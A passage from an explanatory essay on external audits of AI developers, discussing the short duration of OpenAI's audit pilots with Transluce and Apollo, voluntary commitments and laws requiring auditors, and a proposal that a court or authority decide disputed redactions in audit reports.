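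OpenAI's agreements follow these recommendations well on disclosure of limits and on access to the board's committee. They do less well on continuity, since Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. A company can improve its behaviour just for the length of a six-week pilot, and its model can change a great deal in the six weeks after the pilot ends.

These agreements are voluntary. OpenAI presents them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Some law goes further. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, and a European code of practice that requires independent external evaluators for models. But a duty to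 hire an auditor doesn't specify what the auditor may see, and a company could meet a deadline by choosing a firm that asks to see very little.

### A judge who sees the secret

European data-protection law offers one way to settle such disputes without leaving the decision to the company. In its February 2025 ruling on the Austrian mobile customer (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union left it to an authority or court to see the disputed information and weigh the firm's trade secrets against the customer's right to an explanation.

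If the hypothetical lender claimed that its whole formula was secret, it would have to show a judge the three weights and the cut-off. The judge might conclude that the applicant needs to know that one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision, but doesn't need the weight for income. The applicant would get a usable explanation, a rival would learn little from it, and the lender could not withhold the letter just by calling it a trade secret.

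The same procedure would suit redactions in an audit report. OpenAI would show an outside authority the paragraph it wanted to remove, the assessor would explain why readers needed it, and the authority would decide. OpenAI's committee already plays part of this role, and its members can read the complete findings. But unlike judges, they sit on the board of the foundation connected with the company under audit.

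The ruling concerns a person's right to learn how an automated decision used their data, and it gives the public no right to read an audit of a language model. A legislature would have to create that right or give auditors standing to demand publication.

An authority would also need people who understand the material. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted public oversight partly by arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. That objection is weaker here, because deciding whether a paragraph would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company is a much smaller job than evaluating the model. Judges already make similar decisions about trade secrets in industries they have never worked in.
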